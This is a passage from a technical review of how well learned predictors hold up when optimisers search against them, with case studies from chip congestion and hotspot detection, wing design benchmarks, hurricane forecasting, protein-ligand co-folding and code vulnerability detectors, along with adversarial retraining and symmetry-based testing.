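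The FourCastNet experiment is a clear exception, since versions with similar accuracy on ordinary weather performed very differently on the strongest storms. The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained are another exception. Their ordinary test scores hardly predicted their accuracy on pixelated images.

These findings are compatible. A trend can be strong across models whose accuracy ranges from poor to excellent, yet useless for choosing between models that differ by a fraction of a percentage point, which is the choice engineers usually face. Engineers can reasonably use an ordinary test score to reject a bad model, but to choose among good ones they need a test on the relevant kind of shift.

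### Why these tests cannot settle the question of nearby errors

Regrouping the data changes which inputs are averaged, but those inputs still weren't chosen to mislead the predictor. A congestion network could do equally well on familiar and new circuits, yet fail on both when a search for misleading inputs moves 1 per cent of the cells, and the regrouped test would miss those failures just as the original did.

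The two kinds of test can give very different impressions of one model design, as they did for GenCast. A version of GenCast forecast the record heat of 2022 better than the conventional ensemble. Imgrund and colleagues could steer GenCast's forecasts for dates in the same year with tiny changes to the starting data.

A bad score on new groups doesn't prove that there are errors close to familiar inputs. For example, a program that predicts the average binding strength for every complex would be badly wrong about unusually strong or weak binders, but no change to the input would change its answer.

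Regrouped tests give a useful hint in one case, under-sensitivity, where a model misses small changes that ought to matter. A model that does well only when it has seen a similar example may be returning something close to that example's answer, and will then tend to miss such changes. Škrinjar and colleagues connect their results with experiments by Masters and colleagues, in which co-folding models left ligands in pockets that mutations should have ruined. They warn that even for familiar complexes, a small change to a ligand can alter how it binds without altering the prediction. Checking the hint from a regrouped test still requires pairs of nearly identical complexes whose measured structures differ.

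To test for over-sensitivity, researchers would have to search for damaging changes to inputs from the new groups and recompute the correct answers. *PPAPlace* came close to this when it moved cells on excluded circuits and reran the router, but it chose the directions at random, so the test measured the typical accuracy of the predicted slopes rather than their largest possible errors.

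## Evidence from predictors in use

A program that improves a design by following a predictor searches for inputs with unusually good predictions, and some of those predictions are good only because the predictor is wrong. A weather model or a program that predicts where a drug binds can also be used without such a search. Its record in that use doesn't measure how accurate it would be on inputs chosen by a search.

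### How picking the best prediction goes wrong

Suppose a chip designer has 100 placements, all with a true delay of exactly 10 nanoseconds. A predictor estimates each delay with a random, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.2 nanoseconds. The designer keeps the placement with the lowest predicted delay. Because the true delays are equal, the predictions differ only in their errors, so the designer always picks the placement with the most flattering error. Among 100 such errors, the most flattering is on average 2.51 standard deviations from zero, and the predicted delay of the chosen placement is about

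10 − 2.51 × 0.2 ≈ 9.5 nanoseconds

The designer expects a gain of 5 per cent but gets none. Every placement is valid, nobody has tampered with anything, and the predictor's typical error on a random test set is still 0.2. Screening more candidates makes the effect slowly worse. The largest error in a candidate's favour averages 1.54 standard deviations among 10 candidates, 3.24 among 1,000 and 4.86 among a million.

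James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove a more general version in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*. If the errors average zero and large ones are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected over-prediction for the candidate chosen from N candidates is at most 2σ√(ln N). In the example, this limit is 0.86 nanoseconds and the actual value is 0.50.

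Real candidates also differ in quality. If the true delays vary with standard deviation τ, the share of the promised gain that is real is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2, 80 per cent of the predicted gain is real, and choosing by prediction works well. But once a search has discarded the poor designs, the remaining candidates are similar in quality. If τ falls to 0.1, only 20 per cent of the predicted gain is real. The predictor therefore becomes less trustworthy as optimisation proceeds, even if its errors stay the same size.

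The chosen design can even be worse than a random one if the predictor makes larger errors on unusual designs. Suppose 90 of the 100 placements are familiar, with a true delay of 10 nanoseconds and errors of 0.2. The other ten are unusual, with a true delay of 10.3 and errors of 0.6. The lowest predicted delay averages about 9.5 among the familiar placements and about 9.4 among the unusual ones. The designer then picks an unusual, slower placement about 60 per cent of the time, although only a tenth of the candidates are unusual.

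Ma and Zhao prove that a predictor's R², the share of the variation in true quality that it explains, can be almost perfect even when its top choice is the worst candidate available. They also trained 432 predictors on tasks for which they knew every candidate's true quality. In the least favourable setting, the rank correlation between R² and the quality of the predictors' choices was only 0.33. The candidates were neural-network designs and training settings, so the experiment is evidence about selection in general, not about physical engineering.

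Many design programs change the design in whichever direction most improves the prediction, rather than only choosing from a list. Holtz and Cheng found their misleading layouts this way.

### Wings chosen by their predicted performance

In offline design optimisation, a program proposes designs using only existing data and a predictor trained on them, and engineers test the proposals afterwards. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for aircraft wings, includes a method of this kind. Thirty-eight numbers describe each wing, and the goal is a high ratio of lift to drag. AeroTransformer, a learned predictor, estimates the ratio in about a second, while meshing and simulating the flow takes an average of 30 processor-core hours.

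The method used 4,096 predictions to search for good wings, then simulated the 32 wings with the best predicted scores. Yang and colleagues repeated this ten times at each of three loads. At low load, none of the 320 simulations returned a valid score. At medium load, 26 per cent did, and at high load, 37 per cent did.

AeroTransformer was trained only on wings whose simulations had finished, and it often predicts excellent scores for wings that the simulator fails to simulate. A missing score doesn't prove that the prediction was wrong, because the software may have failed to build a mesh around the wing or run out of time. Yang and colleagues retried 1,913 wings that had failed at the meshing stage, this time with more mesh layers, and 605 meshed successfully. The original procedure is still reliable on familiar shapes, since it meshed 999 of 1,000 wings that had already succeeded in the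 source dataset.

The wings that did get a valid score were good. At medium load, the method's best wings had an average ratio of about 33.2, slightly above the 33.04 of a similar method that used each simulation result to guide its next proposals. But the second method got valid scores for 77 per cent of its wings. The main harm from following the predictor alone was therefore wasted simulations, and there is little sign that it led to poor wings being accepted.

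Some of the errors clearly made wings look better than they were. In one low-load run, an AI agent chose a wing with a predicted ratio of 18.30, but the simulator returned 16.04. The agent's next wing had a higher predicted ratio, 19.08, but a lower simulated one, 15.74. In a medium-load run, AeroTransformer's predictions stayed within 0.5 per cent of the simulator's results. Yang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

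In another *WingBench* experiment, test scores were a poor guide to how classifiers performed on the inputs that mattered, which were wings proposed by optimisers. Yang and colleagues trained the classifiers to predict which wings would fail in the simulator. The classifiers' AUC was between 0.65 and 0.71 in cross-validation on the source data, but ranged from 0.41 to 0.75 on the optimisers' wings. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing.

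*ShapeBench* (2026), another benchmark for aerodynamic design, found that optimisers could exploit even well-trained and carefully validated predictors. Some searches produced physically impossible scores, and others pushed the design to the edge of the permitted range, where the predictor is least reliable. Developers of offline methods treat such exploitation as a standard problem. One of the comparison methods in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) trains the predictor to give low estimates for unfamiliar designs.

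The wing benchmarks confirm that optimisers find bad predictions without an attacker. But designs at the edge of the range are a distribution shift, unlike the slightly altered layouts in the chip experiment, so the benchmarks don't show how close the mispredicted designs are to ordinary ones.

### Congestion predictors that steer placement

A placement program typically starts with the cells bunched together and spreads them out over several hundred iterations. Developers usually train congestion predictors on finished placements, but a program that uses a predictor for guidance also needs predictions for unfinished placements. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Distribution Shift for Congestion Optimization in Global Placement*, measured a large difference in cell positions and wire-density maps between early and final iterations.

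They then tested three versions of the placement program DREAMPlace on 20 circuits, using a commercial router to calculate the true congestion. The first version used no congestion predictor. The second moved cells to lower the predicted congestion. The third added another network that forecasts the density maps 50 iterations ahead and passes them to the congestion predictor. The table shows the congestion of the worst tile, averaged over the circuits, and the number of circuits where guidance from the predictor made it worse.

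| Version | Horizontal congestion | Vertical congestion | Circuits made worse: horizontal | vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 1.64 | 3.13 | – | – |
| Predictor | 1.62 | 3.07 | 8 | 9 |
| Predictor with forecast maps | 1.51 | 2.93 | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary predictor reduced average congestion by only 1 or 2 per cent and harmed almost as many circuits as it helped. On one circuit, vertical congestion doubled from 0.42 to 0.84 and total wire length grew by 17 per cent. The forecast maps reduced prediction error by up to 34.8 per cent, and congestion then fell by 8.0 per cent horizontally and 6.4 per cent vertically. Some individual changes may be due to chance, because the measure depends on a single tile and the results table gives one value per circuit. The improvement from the second version to the third is probably not due to chance, because it is so consistent.

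Unfinished placements would differ from finished ones even if the program never exploited the predictor's errors. Zheng and colleagues measured this mismatch in ordinary DREAMPlace, without a predictor steering the cells. Their experiment therefore shows that a predictor can be a poor guide on valid inputs, but it doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar inputs from the effect of exploiting errors. Researchers could separate the two by comparing predicted and true congestion in finished placements, with and without steering. If steering exploits the predictor's errors, the predictions should be too low mainly in the steered placements.

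*EGGPlacer* (2026) uses a learned predictor to steer placements away from hot spots and checks the results with HotSpot, a thermal simulator. It compared the predicted and simulated improvements in temperature across four versions of the method and 20 benchmark circuits. The results suggested that optimisation moved the placements away from the training data, which led the predictor to overestimate the improvement in the highest temperatures. Such overestimates would be expected if the optimiser favoured placements that the predictor wrongly rated as cooler, but *EGGPlacer* presents its explanation as possible, not proven.

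Steering a design by a learned predictor can work, partly because the steering stops early. In a trial on one circuit, *PPAPlace* followed its predictor's slope, and the true timing improved for about 20 steps, then began to get worse after step 22. The damage was small, with a normalised worst slack of 0.76 after 30 steps and 0.77 after 50. *PPAPlace* also reports that an earlier program, RoutePlacer, used a learned congestion penalty to reduce routing overflow by up to 16 per cent.

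Other developers have tried to rely less on a fixed congestion map. *GRADPlace* (2026) points out that a global router shows where the wiring demand is for the current placement but not how it would shift if the cells moved. *GRADPlace* therefore runs the router from time to time and, between runs, recalculates the likely wire paths from the current pin positions.

### Bad results from a bad objective

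A poor chip can have causes other than a wrong prediction. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) introduced ChiPBench in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*. It takes placements through the full design process and measures the finished chips. They tested six AI placement programs on 20 circuits, and all six produced worse chips overall than Hier-RTLMP, a conventional program that uses the logical structure of the design.

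Most AI placement programs try to minimise wire length, estimated as half the perimeter of the box around each group of connected pins. They can calculate this number exactly from the coordinates, so they don't need to predict it. But in ChiPBench, the wire length of the large blocks had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the worst slack, a measure of final timing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the programs neglected other factors, such as regular arrangement of the blocks and the flow of data between them.

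Conventional software fails in the same way when it minimizes wire length. On five of the circuits, DREAMPlace achieved the shortest wires of any method compared in *PPAPlace*, but its worst negative slack averaged 1.61 times that of Hier-RTLMP. ChiPBench is therefore strong evidence that wire length is a poor objective, but it provides almost no evidence about whether learned predictors are reliable.

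The program LaMPlace uses a learned predictor trained on timing estimated before routing. *PPAPlace* found a rank correlation of only 0.05 between that estimate and the final timing, so even a predictor that reproduced the estimate perfectly would be almost useless for ranking finished chips by timing. An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem, because the test answers would come from the same estimate. Timing estimated after global routing had a correlation of 0.86 with the final result, which makes it a far better training target.

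When a chip turns out badly, engineers can calculate the true value of the quantity the predictor was trained to estimate. The predictor is at fault if its estimate was much too favourable, and the objective is at fault if the estimate was accurate.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters cannot choose the weather, so they cannot select inputs that favor the model. Live forecasts also avoid any overlap between test and training data, because the model makes its prediction before the storm happens.

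The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). According to AFP, Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead, and the center ranks it among its best tools. Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). The model predicted storm paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and storm strength about equally well.

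The official forecast is a demanding standard because it comes from experts who can consult many models. But the comparison ends before the Atlantic season's usual peak around 10 September, and it includes fewer independent cases than forecasts. The center issues a forecast every six hours, so a storm that lasts a week produces 28. If the model incorrectly predicts the winds steering that storm, most of the 28 may be wrong for the same reason. A few more storms could therefore change the percentages noticeably.

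This record is good evidence that serious errors on real hurricanes are too rare to cancel the model's advantage. It provides little information about how the model handles small, carefully chosen changes to the starting data, like those Imgrund and colleagues used to mislead GenCast. Observation errors are largely accidental and would rarely match such changes, so a live record resembles a test with random perturbations, in which most predictors do well.

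### Drug molecules with unpublished structures

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested co-folding models on structures that they could not have seen in training. The researchers had measured the structures of small molecules attached to Mac1, a coronavirus enzyme, during their own drug project and had not published them. The study included 557 molecules in its first version and 551 in its revised version, and 489 of the 551 had structures clear enough for judging the predictions.

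AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70 per cent of the molecules correctly by the usual standard of 2 ångströms, and Boltz-2 placed 53 per cent. DOCK3.7, a conventional program with a physics-based score, placed 40 per cent. One peer reviewer objected that DOCK3.7 had to fit every molecule into a single fixed structure of the enzyme and might have done better with others. The researchers replied that they wanted to compare the methods under reasonable conditions, not to find the best settings for docking. The use of a single structure may account for some of the gap between DOCK3.7 and the learned predictors.

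A failure that affects fewer than a tenth of the structures is hard to see in the success rate. Some molecules change the shape of the enzyme when they bind, and AlphaFold 3 often missed these changes. It predicted only 4 of the 19 cases in which part of the enzyme's backbone was twisted, and none of the 20 in which a loop had moved by about 8 ångströms. It also predicted 8 twists that were not there. Crystal packing may have helped to stabilise some of the unusual shapes, so they might be less common in solution.

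When the input changes from one real drug candidate to another, the enzyme's shape changes but the predicted shape usually doesn't. This is under-sensitivity on valid inputs with measured answers. Masters and colleagues had no measured answers for the mutated proteins in their experiments. AlphaFold 3 often placed the molecule correctly even when it got the enzyme's shape wrong. A chemist who needs only the molecule's position might never notice the error, but one designing a new molecule to fit the opened loop would be working from the wrong shape.

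Boltz-2 also estimates how strongly a molecule binds. For 202 molecules with measured strengths, its estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the measurements, much higher than docking's. But most of the estimates were too strong, and their average error was 1.6 kilocalories per mole, compared with 0.93 for predicting the average strength for every molecule. A simple linear correction reduced Boltz-2's error to about 0.7, so its estimates were useful for ranking the molecules but not as raw values.

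### Separating binders from false alarms

All the Mac1 molecules with measured structures were known to bind. A drug search usually has the harder task of finding the few binders among a huge number of candidates. The same study therefore examined three earlier searches, in which researchers used docking to rank between 138 million and 1.7 billion molecules and tested hundreds of them in the laboratory. The table gives each method's AUC as a percentage, so 50 is no better than guessing.

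| Target | Molecules tested | True binders | Docking | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 506 | 201 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 56.1 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | about 71 | about 71 | 46.4 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 247 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 60.5 |

AlphaFold 3 had been among the best at placing known binders. The researchers ranked the molecules by its confidence score, which isn't designed to measure binding, and the ranking was close to chance on two of the three targets. Boltz-2, which was designed to estimate binding strength, did about as well as docking overall and better only on the σ2 receptor. The σ2 results appeared in 2021 and the dopamine results in 2019, both before Boltz-2's training cutoff, so some of them might have been in its training data. Docking did better on AmpC, whose results appeared in 2025.

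The researchers concede that the comparison may favour docking, because docking selected most of the molecules. This selection could also count against docking, because a molecule that docking ranked highly and that then failed in the laboratory is a docking error by definition, while AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 played no part in choosing it. The researchers deliberately included some molecules with mediocre and poor docking scores, which makes the comparison fairer.

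Of the 1,293 molecules tested against AmpC, 1,046 were not inhibitors. Binders are rare, so even a good method produces many false positives when it ranks 1.7 billion candidates. But some of these molecules ranked highly because docking, which uses a physics-based formula, overestimated how well they bind. Picking the top-ranked candidates therefore favors such errors with any fast approximation, learned or not.

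In the study, the errors of AlphaFold 3 on the Mac1 molecules had a correlation of 0.72 with those of Chai-1 and 0.45 with those of docking. Checking one co-folding model against another may therefore miss mistakes that both make, and agreement with docking is better evidence that a prediction is correct.

### Why there are so few accident reports

None of these studies reports a scrapped chip, a failed part or a similar loss traced to a learned predictor giving a wrong answer on a valid input. The closest case comes from materials science. Ma and Zhao describe an autonomous laboratory that used machine-learned stability rankings to choose what to make, and reportedly made dozens of new compounds within weeks. Other scientists re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of these compounds were misidentified or already known. The mistakes were mostly about what the laboratory had made,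 so they don't show that the stability predictions were wrong.

The lack of reported losses is weak evidence that predictors are reliable, because engineers usually run the reference solver before they build anything. A bad prediction therefore wastes computing time but rarely leads to a faulty product. In *WingBench*, 4,009 of 6,629 simulation requests returned no score, and nobody would report these as accidents. A bad prediction may also lead a company to reject a better design, which would go unnoticed. In chip design, some predictors may not yet have been used enough to do much damage. *GOALPlace* (2024) says that limited accuracy hinders industry from using congestion predictors in place of slower, more accurate methods.

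Companies also have little reason to publish their failures. Suppose that 10,000 projects use a predictor, 1 per cent of them suffer a loss because of it, and the public hears about 1 in 100 such losses. The expected number of public reports is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

and the chance of no report at all is about 37 per cent. There could thus easily be complete silence even though 100 projects had suffered losses.

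A good record in use shows that a predictor has been worth having for the inputs it received and with the checks that people applied. This is clearly true of DeepMind's hurricane model. But such a record applies only to the way the predictor was used. If a company has used a congestion predictor only to check finished layouts and then puts it inside a placement program, the program will search for layouts with low predicted congestion. The predictor's average error on past layouts is then a poor guide to its error on the layouts that the program chooses.

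## Experiments on making and checking predictors robust

Developers can also use the damaging inputs that a search finds as training data. They compute the correct answer for each input, train the predictor on these examples, and repeat the search to see whether it still finds damaging inputs.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training aims to reduce the worst-case risk instead:

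minimise over the weights: E[ max over valid z near x of loss(f(z), y(z)) ]

Training alternates between two steps. First, a search holds the weights fixed and alters some of the training inputs to make the loss as large as possible. Then the training program holds the altered inputs fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. The adjusted network has different weak points, so the search has to run again.

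If changing an input cannot affect the correct answer, the original answer can still be used as the training label. Otherwise, keeping the original answer trains the predictor not to respond to a change that matters, so a predictor that was too sensitive becomes not sensitive enough. Sun therefore trains on recomputed answers, and also calculates how the solver's answer changes with the input to direct the search toward inputs where the predictor and solver differ. On three standard flow problems, this improved both ordinary and worst-case accuracy. For flow through porous material, it worked much better than searching for predictions that violate the governing equation.

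### Retraining the chip predictors

Liu and colleagues retrained their 9-layer hotspot detector in two rounds. In the first, they searched for assist features that would hide the 2,070 training hotspots the detector recognised. This produced 1,725 altered clips that passed the detector but were still defective in simulation. They labelled these clips as hotspots and added them to the training data. In the second round, they searched against the retrained detector and added another 2,141 clips.

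After each round, they searched again for ways to hide hotspots that were not in the training data. The success rate fell from 99.7 per cent to 73.6 and then 37.2 per cent, while the detector's accuracy on ordinary clips stayed at 0.73. The search also had to add more rectangles, 7.2 on average instead of 5.3. Repeating the search is essential, since changes designed for the old network could fail on the new one merely because the two differ.

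These rates cover only the search that uses the detector's weights. They also count clips that the added features had repaired, so the share of real errors may be below 37.2 per cent. The retraining used only the altered clips that were still defective, so the detector may have learned to associate added assist features with defects and may now reject successful repairs. Testing it on the repaired clips would settle this.

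Holtz and Cheng used their own search to alter about half of the layouts in each training batch and kept the router's map as the correct answer. The table shows each network's error and structural similarity before and after retraining.

| Change to the layout | Convolutional: error | similarity | Graph: error | similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039 → 0.039 | 0.804 → 0.797 | 0.035 → 0.039 | 0.813 → 0.797 |
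| Random, 1% of cells | 0.042 → 0.042 | 0.797 → 0.712 | 0.038 → 0.042 | 0.797 → 0.693 |
| Search for a low score, 1% | 0.079 → 0.056 | 0.626 → 0.683 | 0.074 → 0.040 | 0.613 → 0.764 |
| Search for a low score, 5% | 0.095 → 0.053 | 0.515 → 0.618 | 0.089 → 0.041 | 0.503 → 0.739 |
| Search for a large error, 1% | 0.106 → 0.043 | 0.453 → 0.701 | 0.174 → 0.041 | 0.446 → 0.694 |
| Search for a large error, 5% | 0.147 → 0.044 | 0.433 → 0.719 | 0.184 → 0.042 | 0.422 → 0.695 |

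Retraining greatly reduced the errors on the searched layouts and seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly on unaltered ones. But the paper reports the same error (0.0393) and similarity (0.7970) on unaltered layouts for both retrained networks. Two networks of different design are unlikely to match to four decimal places, so one pair of figures may be a copying mistake, in which case that network's loss of accuracy is unknown.

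On randomly altered layouts, similarity fell by about 0.09 for one network and 0.10 for the other, which is more than it fell on unaltered layouts. The larger drop could also matter more in practice, because a placement program makes many small moves that aren't designed to mislead the network.

Holtz and Cheng do not say clearly whether they ran a new search against the retrained networks, and some of their figures suggest that the search no longer worked properly. The search meant to lower the convolutional network's congestion score ended with scores of 0.011 and 0.012, which are higher than the 0.010 for the unaltered layouts. For the graph network, the search for a large error by moving 1 per cent of the cells produced a slightly smaller error than moving the same number at random. Reusing changes found for the original networks would produce this pattern, as would a new search in which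 the retrained network's gradients no longer led towards its errors. In either case, the true worst-case errors may be higher than the table shows.

### Retraining a flow predictor with recomputed answers

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* compares training methods that each use 600 solver runs. The networks predict how a velocity profile develops under Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid flow. The search adds a smooth bump to the starting profile, and the solver recomputes the answer. The largest bumps are 30 to 60 per cent as high as a typical profile's peak.

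| Training | Error on unaltered profiles | Error after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth profiles only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps added | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Bumps placed at weak spots found by a search | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| The same, with a layer that filters the input | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Training with random bumps removed most of the extra error but slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. Training with bumps at weak spots did better on both measures, which supports the theoretical point that the task does not require a trade-off between them when the solver supplies the answers. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, because this network trained for about 28 additional rounds of 100 passes through the data, while the first two networks had 200 passes in total.

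In the last row, the average error is also lower after the search for the worst bumps (0.83 per cent) than before it (1.21 per cent). A true worst case on the same profiles could not be lower, because the search could choose a bump of zero height and leave the profile unaltered. The search therefore missed the worst bumps, optimized something other than this error, or was run on different test profiles.

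### Whether robustness carries over to other changes

A predictor trained to withstand one kind of valid change may still be fragile to another. Holtz and Cheng report that each network improved most on the measure that guided the search during training, but they tested only moves within a tile. Researchers in software security have run a much broader test.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, studied networks that read a function's source code and predict whether it contains a security flaw. These detectors don't replace a simulation, but a program can be changed in many ways and remain a valid input. For example, renaming a parameter, adding a comment or inserting code that never runs leaves any flaw unchanged.

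They applied 11 such rewrites to two datasets and tested six detectors. They trained each detector on ordinary code, on code with the same rewrite as the test code, and on code with a different rewrite. The table shows how much the average score fell compared with training and testing on ordinary code.

| Dataset and score | Trained on ordinary code | Trained on the same rewrite | Trained on a different rewrite |
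|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE, accuracy | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| VulDeePecker, F1 | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0.059 |

Training on the same rewrite used in testing restored an average of 69.0 per cent of the lost score on CodeXGLUE and 66.2 per cent on the other dataset. Training on a different rewrite increased the loss by an average of 30.2 per cent on CodeXGLUE, where all six detectors did worse, and by 77.5 per cent on the other dataset. The 77.5 per cent figure averages each detector's percentage change, so it gives a lot of weight to detectors that had lost very little to begin with. The average loss on that dataset grew by about 37 per cent, from 0.043 to 0.059, and two of the six detectors did slightly better than before.

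Training on a mixture of rewrites that excluded the tested one recovered part of the lost performance. Several of the 11 rewrites are similar (three add or remove comments, for example), so the mixture often included a rewrite close to the tested one. The experiment therefore shows that varied training helps, but not that it helps against a new kind of change.

Later studies of vulnerability detectors mostly found similar results. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) rewrote conditions and loops and found that most models lost accuracy, by varying amounts. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI for code, found that a detector's ordinary accuracy does not indicate its robustness. According to *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026), training on rewritten code has often produced limited and inconsistent gains.

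Other developers tried to remove irrelevant details from the input. *LLMxCPG* (2025) gives its detector only the parts of a program that could matter for a flaw. Comments never reach the detector, so removing them cannot change its output. But inserting code that never runs lowered the F1 score on one dataset from 0.62 to 0.49, because the filter does not remove everything irrelevant. *ConceptCoder* (2026) first trained models to recognise concepts related to security flaws. This improved their scores on code with misleading names and unused calls, although the training did not include code rewritten in these ways.

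A detector's output also has to change when a programmer repairs a flaw. Risse and Böhme paired 13,100 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. Detectors trained on ordinary data were 65.7 per cent accurate on the ordinary test but 43.4 per cent on the pairs, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer language models. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones, then tested it on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. It flagged 97.5 per cent of the vulnerable functions and 94.4 per cent of the repaired ones as vulnerable. After training with written reasoning, the figures were 63.4 and 59.7 per cent. The model raised far fewer false alarms but was hardly better at telling the two versions apart.

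Some of these errors come from bad labels. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled as vulnerable and confirmed a flaw in only 68. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) add in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that it is rarely possible to tell whether a function is safe without knowing how the rest of the program calls it. These labelling problems weaken the test on repaired functions more than the test on rewrites, because the test on rewrites compares scores on the same labels before and after the rewrite.

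Results from image classifiers are more encouraging. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared ways of altering training images. Methods that produced some images very close to the originals improved overall robustness to noise, deliberate attacks and new image styles. A method that changed only the style produced no such images and did not improve overall robustness. Training on one kind of change can therefore make a model more robust to others, but the code experiments show that developers cannot assume it will.

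### Checking predictions against each other

Retraining and testing with recomputed answers both take many solver runs. Metamorphic relations, such as the rotation checks on interatomic potentials, avoid this cost.

A violation can even put a lower limit on the error. Let T be a reflection, and suppose the true flow for a reflected input is exactly the reflected flow. Then

‖f(Tx) − T f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(Tx) − S(Tx)‖ + ‖f(x) − S(x)‖

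If the predictor's two answers differ by d after reflection, at least one is wrong by at least d/2. This holds only if the relation is exact for the solver, so testers need to screen each relation before using it.

Li and colleagues did this for MeshGraphNets, a network that predicts how a fluid flows past a cylinder from one moment to the next. They accept a relation, use it only as a stress test, postpone it or reject it, depending on whether it meets their four conditions.

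A test for conservation of mass needs a tolerance larger than the numerical error. In an incompressible fluid, as much flows into any small region as flows out, so the divergence (the net outflow) is zero. But a computer estimates the divergence from velocities at separate mesh points, and on this coarse mesh even the correct reference flow appears to have some, so it would fail a test with a tolerance close to zero. Li and colleagues found that the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to the spacing of the points. They postponed the exact test and checked only that the predicted flow's divergence was at most 50 per cent larger than the reference flow's. The network passed all 162 of these checks, which rules out a gross failure but doesn't show that it conserves mass.

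Renumbering the mesh points left the predictions exactly the same. MeshGraphNets applies the same rule to every point, whatever its number, so this result confirms that the software works as designed but doesn't show that the predictions are accurate.

The mirror test was harder to interpret. The cylinder sits 7.2 millimetres off-centre and the mesh is not symmetrical, so reflected points don't land on existing ones. Li and colleagues had to use values from the nearest point, which introduces an error. In the first ten frames, the violation was typically about four times this error, and the network failed all 180 tests across six trained versions and three simulations. But the network may have magnified the error, so these failures don't prove that it treats up and down differently.

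A test for mirror symmetry used a perfectly symmetrical mesh without a cylinder. The reflected predictions differed by 110 per cent in relative terms, and all 18 tests failed. This proves that the network lacks mirror symmetry. But an empty channel is unlike the network's training data, so the size of the difference doesn't indicate how large its errors are on ordinary flows.

The same screening gave different results for air flowing over a wing section. Air at these speeds is compressible, and its density varied by a typical factor of 2.25 across the flow, so Li and colleagues rejected the zero-divergence relation as physically false. They rejected the mirror relation because the wing meets the air at an angle. That left only the renumbering relation, and the network passed all 60 tests. A tester who reused the cylinder relations would have reported false faults.

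Even valid relations miss many errors. Li and colleagues put ten faults into the flow predictor's software, and their relations caught five. The relations never detected a fault that multiplied every output by the same factor, up to four. They caught a fault that set the cross-stream velocity to zero at 99 per cent of the points but missed one that set it to zero everywhere, because output with a uniform fault satisfies the same symmetries as a correct flow.

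### Built-in symmetries, certified bounds, warnings and fallback

Developers can build a relation into the network so that it holds for every input. Li and colleagues tested Fourier neural operators, which treat every position in a repeating domain alike. When the input was shifted, the output shifted correctly in all 24 tests, but the same networks failed all 24 tests of a conservation law. A built-in symmetry completely removes one type of error but doesn't guarantee that the network avoids others. Developers of a congestion predictor would get a similar effect by extending the bounding boxes in RUDY, its wire-density estimate, to the tile edges.

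A certified bound is a proof that no change to the input within stated limits can move the prediction by more than a stated amount. One way to compute it is to replace each input with its range of possible values and carry these ranges through the network layer by layer. Unlike a search, this cannot miss a bad input, but the ranges usually widen at every layer, so the bound may be too loose to be useful. Holtz and Cheng chose not to try such methods, and none of the experiments on chip, flow or weather models described so far includes a certified bound.

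RUDY would make a certificate especially difficult. Two connected pins in neighbouring tiles can be arbitrarily close to the border between the tiles, so the term 1/width has no upper limit. Unless the program caps the density, this input to the network has an infinite range. Extending the boxes to the tile edges shrinks the range to a single value.

Uncertainty estimates are meant to warn users about unreliable predictions. A common method is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. This would have flagged the altered chip clips that only one of Liu and colleagues' detectors misclassified. However, a placement program that lowers the average prediction of several networks would search for layouts that all of them get wrong.

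Other warning signals have performed worse. AlphaFold 3 left ligands in ruined binding pockets at nearly the same rate whatever its confidence score. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* reports that standard anomaly detection missed every successful change to a single input in the earlier heat-exchanger study. The search had kept each value within the normal range, so a monitor for unusual values had little to detect.

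The most reliable safeguard is to run the reference solver before acting on a prediction. In the lithography experiment, this showed that 77 to 87 per cent of apparent repairs were still defective. The added time depends on how often the solver runs. If each heat-exchanger simulation takes 45 to 90 minutes, sending 5 per cent of cases to the solver adds an average of two to five minutes per prediction. If the solver runs only after a warning, errors that cause no warning will go undetected, so engineers should also check a random sample of the other cases.

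### A test plan for a congestion predictor

An engineer considering a congestion network trained on CircuitNet could test it for serious errors, defined here as predictions that are further from the router's map than a blank map would be.

1. Train one copy of the network on the four RISCY and RISCY-FPU designs, leaving out both versions of zero-riscy. Train another copy on the same number of layouts drawn from all six designs. Test both on zero-riscy layouts that neither has seen. The difference shows how much relatives in the training data improve the score. Scoring RUDY on the same layouts shows whether the network is better than the quick estimate it would replace.

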